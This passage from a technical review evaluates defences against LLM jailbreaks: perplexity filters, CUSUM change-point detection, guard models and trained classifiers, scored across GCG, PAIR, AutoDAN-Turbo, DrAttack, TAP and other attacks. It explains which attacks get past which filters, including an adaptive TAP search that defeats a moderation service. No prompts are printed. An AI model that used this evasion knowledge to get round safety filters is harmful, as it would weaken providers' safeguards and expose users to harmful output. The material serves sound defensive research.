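| Llama 2 13B | 0.74 | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
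| Vicuna 7B | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.85 | 0.82 |
| Vicuna 13B | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.85 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.83 | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.91 |

Alshaalan and Rodrigues tuned each threshold on four-fifths of the prompts and tested it on the remaining fifth, repeating this five times. CPD Online's F1 had a standard deviation of 0.04 to 0.11 across the five tests, as large as most of its lead. Its advantage is fairly convincing on the Llama 2 models but small or absent on Vicuna.

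CPD Online's advantage also depends on setting its threshold with examples of the same kind of attack. When one attack family was left out while setting the threshold and then used for testing, the average F1 was between 0.45 and 0.49 for CPD Online and between 0.47 and 0.51 for the best window. These scores are low partly because harmless prompts greatly outnumber the attacks of a single family. AUROC was comparable for the two methods, so they rank prompts about equally well on an unfamiliar attack, and a threshold tuned on other attacks gives CPD Online no lead.

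CPD Online is less affected than the best window when harmless text has higher perplexity. Alshaalan and Rodrigues kept the same attacks but chose harmless prompts with three times the attacks' perplexity. After they reset the thresholds, the best window's average F1 fell from 0.77 to 0.74, while CPD Online's stayed at about 0.82. Services that receive technical documents or many languages may see harmless prompts like these.

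### Where the alarms fall

The same study recorded where in the prompt each detector raised its alarms. The table gives the results for Llama 2 7B at the threshold with the best F1, as shares of the prompts that set off an alarm.

| Detector | Only before the suffix | Before and inside | Only inside the suffix | In a harmless prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPD Online | 0.0% | 0.0% | 79.6% | 20.5% |
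| 1-token window | 1.6% | 12.9% | 46.3% | 39.3% |
| 10-token window | 0.0% | 36.1% | 24.0% | 39.9% |
| 20-token window | 0.0% | 37.9% | 17.0% | 45.1% |

Whenever CPD Online caught an attack, the alarm came inside the suffix. This comparison somewhat favours CPD Online, because a window that starts before the suffix and ends within it counts as "before and inside", even if the suffix tokens alone caused the alarm. Its accumulating total also tends to cross the threshold well after the change, so it is unlikely to raise an alarm too early. A better test of location would measure the distance between the estimated start and the true one, which Alshaalan and Rodrigues do not report.

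The last column gives a clearer view of false alarms. If 20.5 percent of the flagged prompts were harmless, precision was about 80 percent, and with an F1 of 0.82 the recall must have been about 85 percent. With equal numbers of attacks and harmless prompts, the detector must have flagged about 22 percent of the harmless ones. If one prompt in a thousand were an attack, the detector would raise about 260 false alarms for every attack it caught. That is too many for a provider to use the method to refuse prompts at this threshold, though the provider could raise the threshold.

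### Accumulated surprisal does better

Entropy is not the main reason that CPD Online beats the windows. Alshaalan and Rodrigues ran the same CUSUM on surprisal and compared both signals with a plain threshold on single tokens. These are the F1 scores for Llama 2 7B:

| | Surprisal | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Running total (CUSUM) | 0.874 | 0.818 |
| Highest single token | 0.734 | 0.699 |

Accumulation adds 14 points for surprisal and 12 for entropy. Surprisal is the better signal with or without accumulation, and with the CUSUM its AUROC is 0.918, compared with 0.878 for entropy. Alshaalan and Rodrigues still used entropy for the rest of the paper because it lets them calibrate on the system prompt, which they say surprisal does not. A provider with plenty of harmless prompts for calibration might reasonably prefer surprisal.

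The result fits the 2023 labelling method, which also accumulates surprisal. For a suffix that runs to the end of the prompt, labelling its tokens adversarial lowers the method's objective by the sum of each token's surprisal minus a fixed amount (6 nats in the invented example). The method switches to adversarial labels once that sum exceeds λ. A CUSUM on surprisal with a slack of 6 and a threshold of 20 would make nearly the same decision at the last token. The two methods differ mainly in the slack. At 6 nats per token, only gibberish can build up a total, while a much lower slack lets a long run of slightly surprising tokens count as well. Neither study compared the two methods directly.

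Perplexity is a weak detector on this benchmark partly because of how it summarises surprisal. A running total uses every token since the text changed, so it can detect a shift too small to show up in any one window.

### Deciding when to call a guard model

A guard model, such as Meta's widely used Llama Guard, is a language model trained to classify messages as safe or unsafe. Guard models classify messages by their meaning, which entropy scores don't measure, but running one on every message nearly doubles the number of model calls. CPD Online adds almost no computation because the protected model already produces the entropies as it reads the prompt. A system can therefore use CPD Online to screen prompts, calling the guard only when the CUSUM score exceeds a threshold and treating all other prompts as harmless.

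Alshaalan and Rodrigues tested this on a separate stream of 17,297 prompts, of which 724 (4.2 percent) were attacks. The harmless prompts again had high perplexity by design.

| Guard model | F1 without a gate | F1 with CPD Online as gate | Calls saved by CPD Online | Calls saved by the best window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 1 | 0.81 | 0.82 | 42.2% | 18.2% |
| Llama Guard 2 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 33.8% | 13.5% |

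A gate based on whole-prompt perplexity saved 8 calls with the first guard and 27 with the second. Llama Guard 1 took 0.55 seconds per prompt, so checking the whole stream would take about 2 hours and 40 minutes. The CPD Online gate would save about 67 minutes of that.

These savings are a best case, because for each detector Alshaalan and Rodrigues took the highest saving among all thresholds whose F1 matched the best value when rounded to two decimals. At the threshold with the single best F1, the gate saved 22.3 percent of calls for Llama Guard 1 and 16.7 percent for Llama Guard 2. They also chose the thresholds on the same stream they used to measure the savings, so a provider setting a threshold in advance would probably do a little worse.

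The gate also lets some attacks through. With Llama Guard 1, recall fell from 0.85 to 0.82, about 20 more missed attacks out of 724. Precision rose from 0.77 to 0.81 because the gate kept the guard from seeing some harmless prompts that it would have wrongly flagged. A provider that minds missed attacks more than false alarms might not want that trade.

Every attack in the stream had a machine-made suffix, so the test does not show a larger weakness. Plain-English requests and hand-written jailbreaks may never raise entropy above the baseline, so the gate can miss them, as can a perplexity filter that runs before a second check.

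### Conditions the 2026 study did not cover

The six protected models date from 2023 and 2024. Newer models may have different entropy patterns, and attackers may need different suffixes for them, so the thresholds and perhaps the ranking of methods could change. The method also needs the model's probabilities for every token. A company has these for its own models, but outside providers often return only text.

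All the attacks put the unusual text at the end of the user's message. Alshaalan and Rodrigues leave to future work the cases where strange text comes at the beginning or where instructions are hidden in a web page or document that the model retrieves. Strange text at the beginning has no ordinary request before it for comparison, although the system prompt still provides a baseline. Retrieved documents are harder because their entropy may differ from the system prompt's for harmless reasons, such as subject or language.

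The study includes no attack designed to evade CPD Online. The researchers optimised some of the GCG suffixes to get past Llama Guard, and AutoDAN aims for low perplexity, but none of the attacks tries to keep entropy close to the baseline. The researchers warn that attackers may try this. Jain and colleagues' windowed filter did well in its first tests against an informed attacker, but a stronger search later got past a looser filter of the same general kind. Until someone runs a comparable test on CPD Online, its benchmark scores apply only to attackers who do not know it is there.

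## Jailbreaks written in ordinary language

People who write jailbreaks by hand mostly use normal sentences. They put the harmful request in a story, a role or a hypothetical question, and the resulting prompt is about as predictable as any other message. The GPT-2 filter of 2023 missed all 23 such prompts in its test set. In an audit published in August 2026, a perplexity filter caught none of 100 jailbreaks, most of them from public sources.

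### The 2026 audit

A company that sells access to a model can watch the traffic for abuse, but someone who runs an open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download) on their own computer has only the model's safety training and whatever defence they add. *Breaking the Assumptions* (Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy, 2026) tested six defences in that setting.

They took prompts from more than 40 public sources, including Reddit, Discord servers and academic papers, and added some of their own. One prompt they print is a story several hundred words long about the survivors of a plane crash. They ran the prompts on six models with 14 to 35 billion parameters. The guard model Llama Guard 3 labeled each answer as harmful or not, and three people checked a subset of the labels.

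The perplexity filter, run at five thresholds, flagged none of the 3,000 resulting records. The model gave a harmful answer in 346 of them.

Four other defences alter, shorten or rewrite the prompt. With these, average attack success rates ranged from 10.7 to 16.0 percent, compared with 13.3 percent with no defence. The sixth defence monitors whole conversations and missed 88 percent of the successful attacks that were spread over several messages.

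### How much the zero proves

The 3,000 records contain each prompt thirty times, once for every combination of model and threshold. The filter scores only the prompt, so the count of zero detections rests on at most 100 different texts. Testing five thresholds adds no further evidence, because a prompt that stays below the lowest one also stays below the other four. If the 100 prompts were independent, a filter that catches 3 percent of such jailbreaks would still have about a one in twenty chance of catching none. The 346 successes are also counted across all five thresholds, which averages about 69 per threshold.

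The audit cites Alon and Kamfonas's filter as the defence under test, but its detector also differs from theirs. Their filter used GPT-2 perplexity and prompt length, while the audit used a "token-ratio detector" with a ten-token sliding window and thresholds from 2 to 10. Pratap and colleagues do not define the ratio or name a reference model. The ratio may be a window's score divided by a baseline, such as the average for the whole prompt. Pratap and colleagues also write that a token-ratio heuristic filtered another 803 records, but they do not explain how that is consistent with zero detections.

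Most of the successes came from two models:

| Model | Success with no defence | Success with the perplexity filter |
|---|---|---|
| Granite 4.1 | 56% | 52% |
| Phi-4 | 24% | 11% |
| Gemma 4 | 0% | 5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0% | 1.2% |
| OLMo 3.1 | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen 3.6 | 0% | 0% |

Four of the six models refused every prompt on their own, so a prompt the filter missed often did no harm. These refusals don't affect the detection figure, because the filter scores a prompt before the model answers it.

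The two columns should match, because a filter that never fires can't change an answer. The 13-point difference on Phi-4 is larger than chance would usually produce with 100 prompts, and the audit does not explain it. DeepSeek's rate works out to 6 successes in 500 records. Since 6 is not a multiple of five, the number of thresholds, the outcome for at least one prompt changed between thresholds. Random variation in the answers or the labels therefore explains at least part of the difference. Pratap and colleagues also attribute a 14-point rise in Phi-4's success rate to SmoothLLM, a defence that scrambles some of a prompt's characters. That attribution is doubtful, because the rate on the same model differed by 13 points when no defence was acting.

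The selection of prompts also favours the result. The audit defines a "semantic" jailbreak partly as one whose perplexity is in the range of ordinary text, so a filter should do badly on a collection of them. Pratap and colleagues go further and conclude that jailbreaks score at or below harmless text. They report no perplexities and no scores for harmless prompts, so the zero shows only that every jailbreak stayed below the lowest threshold.

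The main finding holds despite these reservations. No prompt in the collection set off the detector at its most sensitive setting, and dozens worked on at least one current model. Earlier results are similar. The human-written jailbreaks of 2023 scored like ordinary text under GPT-2, and the perplexity filter that Zizzo and colleagues tested caught almost nothing in a set without GCG attacks.

### Why no threshold helps

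If a threshold flags a share r of the jailbreaks and a share f of the harmless prompts, a flag is evidence of an attack only when r is larger than f. When r equals f, jailbreaks are as common among the flagged prompts as in all traffic, and when r is smaller, they are less common.

In an invented example, the median perplexity is 40 for harmless prompts and 33 for jailbreaks. The logarithm of perplexity follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.7 in both groups, and one prompt in a thousand is a jailbreak.

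| Flag if perplexity is above | Harmless prompts flagged | Jailbreaks flagged | Share of flags that are jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 0.05% | 0.02% | 0.04% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 5.7% | 0.06% |
| 40 | 50% | 39% | 0.08% |
| 20 | 84% | 76% | 0.09% |

Picking prompts at random would find jailbreaks 0.1 percent of the time, a higher rate than in any row of the table. Lowering the threshold catches more jailbreaks but flags an even larger share of the harmless prompts.

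An engineer could reverse the filter and flag prompts with low perplexity. In this example, flagging everything below 20 would catch 24 percent of the jailbreaks and 16 percent of the harmless prompts, so about one flagged prompt in 680 would be a jailbreak. NVIDIA's check on length divided by perplexity does better because it also uses length.

Perplexity measures how expected the wording is, but harm depends on what the words ask for. "How do I pickle loquats?" is harmless but almost certainly has a higher perplexity than "How do I pick a lock?", a common question that a burglar might ask. Changing one word can make a request dangerous while barely changing its perplexity. If a 20-token request has a mean surprisal of 3 nats and the new word has 2 nats more surprisal than the old one, the perplexity rises from 20.1 to 22.2. A harmless word with the same surprisal would raise it by the same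 amount.

A stronger reference model wouldn't fix this, because it would predict both fluent jailbreaks and fluent harmless prompts better. A detector needs examples of what counts as harmful, and such examples gave the spam-trained likelihood ratio and Zizzo and colleagues' GPT-2 classifier their advantage over plain probability scores.

### A perplexity filter against five attacks

Lin, Niu and colleagues (2026) tested a perplexity filter in the style of Alon and Kamfonas on three chat models in *Re-Triggering Safeguards within LLMs for Jailbreak Detection*. Two of the five attacks, GCG and random search, search for strings that make the jailbreak succeed. In PAIR, a second language model repeatedly rewrites the request. I-FSJ uses examples of the behaviour the attacker wants, and AutoDAN-Turbo combines several strategies. Each cell shows the attack success rate without the filter, then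 with it.

| Attack | Vicuna 13B | Llama 2 7B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 80% → 3% | 3% → 1% | 19% → 2% |
| Random search | 89% → 88% | 90% → 73% | 85% → 71% |
| I-FSJ | 95% → 92% | 98% → 98% | 91% → 91% |
| PAIR | 69% → 69% | 0% → 0% | 31% → 31% |
| AutoDAN-Turbo | 75% → 75% | 31% → 31% | 60% → 60% |

The filter stopped nearly all GCG attacks but had no measurable effect on PAIR or AutoDAN-Turbo. *SoK* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a survey of jailbreak defences, had already described perplexity filters as effective only against attacks with unreadable suffixes. Random search also produces odd strings, but the filter stopped few of these attacks, probably because the string sits inside a longer readable passage that lowers the average perplexity.

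Lin and colleagues also let PAIR and AutoDAN-Turbo adapt to each defence. The attacks' success rates against the perplexity filter did not change, since their prompts were already passing it.

The filter had little effect on ordinary use. AlpacaEval scores did not change, and accuracy on IFEval, which tests instruction following, fell by 0.4 to 3.5 points.

In a separate test on the fluent attacks, Lin and colleagues counted how many successful jailbreaks each of two guard models detected. One of them, GuardReasoner, writes out its reasoning before it decides.

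| Guard model | PAIR (Vicuna) | PAIR (Qwen2.5) | AutoDAN-Turbo (Vicuna) | AutoDAN-Turbo (Qwen2.5) | False alarms, AlpacaEval | False alarms, IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 74% | 61% | 49% | 18% | 0% | 4% |
| GuardReasoner | 99% | 97% | 76% | 65% | 38% | 24% |

Both guards detect many prompts of a kind that the perplexity filter let through. Llama Guard 3 still misses most of the AutoDAN-Turbo prompts that worked on Qwen, and GuardReasoner would raise too many false alarms to be tolerable on a public service.

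Lin and colleagues propose a different detector, which disturbs the model's internal representation of a prompt and checks whether the model then refuses. It matched or came close to GuardReasoner on most of these attacks, with a false alarm rate of 2 percent or less. It takes many more runs of the model, though, because it keeps trying disturbances until one produces a refusal or the search budget runs out. A harmless prompt normally uses the whole budget. Detection reached about 90 percent with a budget of 50 attempts.

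### Trained classifiers in two benchmarks

Zizzo and colleagues first presented their benchmark in 2024, so its guard models are old, but it compares a perplexity filter with trained classifiers on the same prompts. Only the first of its two prompt sets includes GCG attacks. The false positive rates are again estimates, and the DeBERTa classifier was trained on prompts from the same sources as the first set.

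| Detector | Attacks caught, first set | Harmless flagged, first set | Attacks caught, second set | Harmless flagged, second set | Seconds per prompt | Memory (GB) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 perplexity | 9.1% | 10% | 0.3% | 15% | 0.08 | 0.5 |
| DeBERTa classifier | 96.3% | 0.4% | 91.0% | 2.9% | 0.02 | 0.4 |
| Llama Guard 2 | 73.3% | 0.8% | 49.7% | 2.2% | 0.14 | 16.1 |
| Granite Guardian 3.0 | 91.6% | 1.9% | 94.4% | 5.2% | 0.95 | 16.3 |

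The perplexity filter used far less memory than the large guard models, but the small DeBERTa classifier used even less, ran four times as fast and did better on every measure. The filter's remaining advantage is that it needs no training, because someone only has to set a threshold.

The newer benchmark, *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters* (Xin, Chen and colleagues, 2026), tests six detectors, none of them a perplexity filter: OpenAI's moderation service; the guard models Llama Guard, PromptGuard and InjecGuard; GradSafe, which examines a model's gradients; and OpenAI's reasoning model o3, used as a judge. Xin and colleagues wrote a harmless counterpart on the same topic for each of 417 harmful requests. For example, the counterpart to a request for bomb-making instructions asks how bomb technology has evolved. The table gives results on the plain requests, with no jailbreak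 added, and the average time per prompt.

| Detector | Harmful requests caught | Harmless counterparts flagged | Seconds per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI moderation | 77% | 5% | 0.46 |
| Llama Guard | 96% | 6% | 0.03 |
| PromptGuard | 100% | 100% | 0.22 |
| InjecGuard | 47% | 6% | 0.03 |
| GradSafe | 97% | 12% | 40.67 |
| o3 | 99% | 14% | 7.22 |

The paper's text gives the same times in milliseconds, but only seconds are plausible for a reasoning model. At $0.0096 per prompt, checking a million prompts with o3 would cost $9,600.

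A perplexity filter would almost certainly fail on these pairs, because the two requests in a pair use much the same vocabulary. The false alarm rate on them would also be higher than ordinary users would see, since most people do not ask about bombs or school shootings. *GuardrailAgent* (2026), which proposes a guard of its own, reports false positive rates of 0.1 percent for Llama Guard 4 and 2.2 percent for OpenAI's moderation service on the paper's harmless prompts.

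PromptGuard flagged every request in Xin and colleagues' test, harmful or not. Its high detection rates on jailbreaks in the same study therefore do not show that it can distinguish jailbreaks from harmless requests, and they inflate the average over the six detectors. *GuardrailAgent* reports a false positive rate of only 0.6 percent for PromptGuard. The two studies may have used different versions of it or counted its labels differently.

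Xin and colleagues conclude that safety filters currently have the advantage over attacks, because nearly every attack they tried was detected by at least one filter. But an operator normally runs only one or two filters and has to choose them in advance. On jailbreaks collected from real users, *GuardrailAgent* gives defence success rates of 0.54 for Llama Guard 4 and 0.49 for OpenAI's moderation service. A trained classifier is a much better defence against fluent jailbreaks than perplexity, but one that misses about half of them is still weak.

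### What evasion costs the attacker

A classifier can check the model's answer as well as the prompt. Llama Guard let through 42 percent of the prompts from DrAttack, which splits a request into parts, but only 26 percent of cases when it also checked the answers. Measuring the perplexity of the answers would not help in the same way, because text that a model has just written nearly always has low perplexity under that model.

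Xin and colleagues report a trade-off, in which the attacks that evade detection best tend to get fewer harmful answers. Their figures for Mistral 7B and Llama Guard show the pattern, with exceptions:

| Attack | Success with no filter | Prompts flagged | Passed both checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random search with a template | 99% | 100% | 0% |
| TAP (automated rewriting) | 98% | 87% | 8% |
| ReNeLLM (rewriting and nested scenarios) | 85% | 85% | 7% |
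| DrAttack (split requests) | 67% | 58% | 26% |
| AdvPrompter (readable suffixes) | 46% | 93% | 6% |
| CodeChameleon (requests recast as code) | 42% | 43% | 20% |

Random search almost always works on the unprotected model, but Llama Guard always flags it. DrAttack and CodeChameleon get past Llama Guard more often but fail more often on the unprotected model. AdvPrompter does poorly against both. Its suffixes are readable enough to pass a perplexity filter, but Llama Guard flagged 93 percent of its prompts because the harmful request before the suffix is still readable.

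These attacks did not take Llama Guard into account, so we can't conclude much from the comparison about an attacker who does. Xin and colleagues tested that case on a small scale, using TAP against OpenAI's moderation service. Ordinary TAP succeeded in 28.4 percent of attempts with the filter in place. When the search also had to produce answers that passed the filter, the rate rose to 88.3 percent, compared with 97.6 percent without a filter. The average number of search rounds rose from 2.03 to 3.42. Xin and colleagues take this as evidence that filters meaningfully increase the work an attack requires. Filters do increase it, but fewer than two extra rounds is little work for an automated attack. PAIR and AutoDAN-Turbo got past the perplexity filter without even that extra work.
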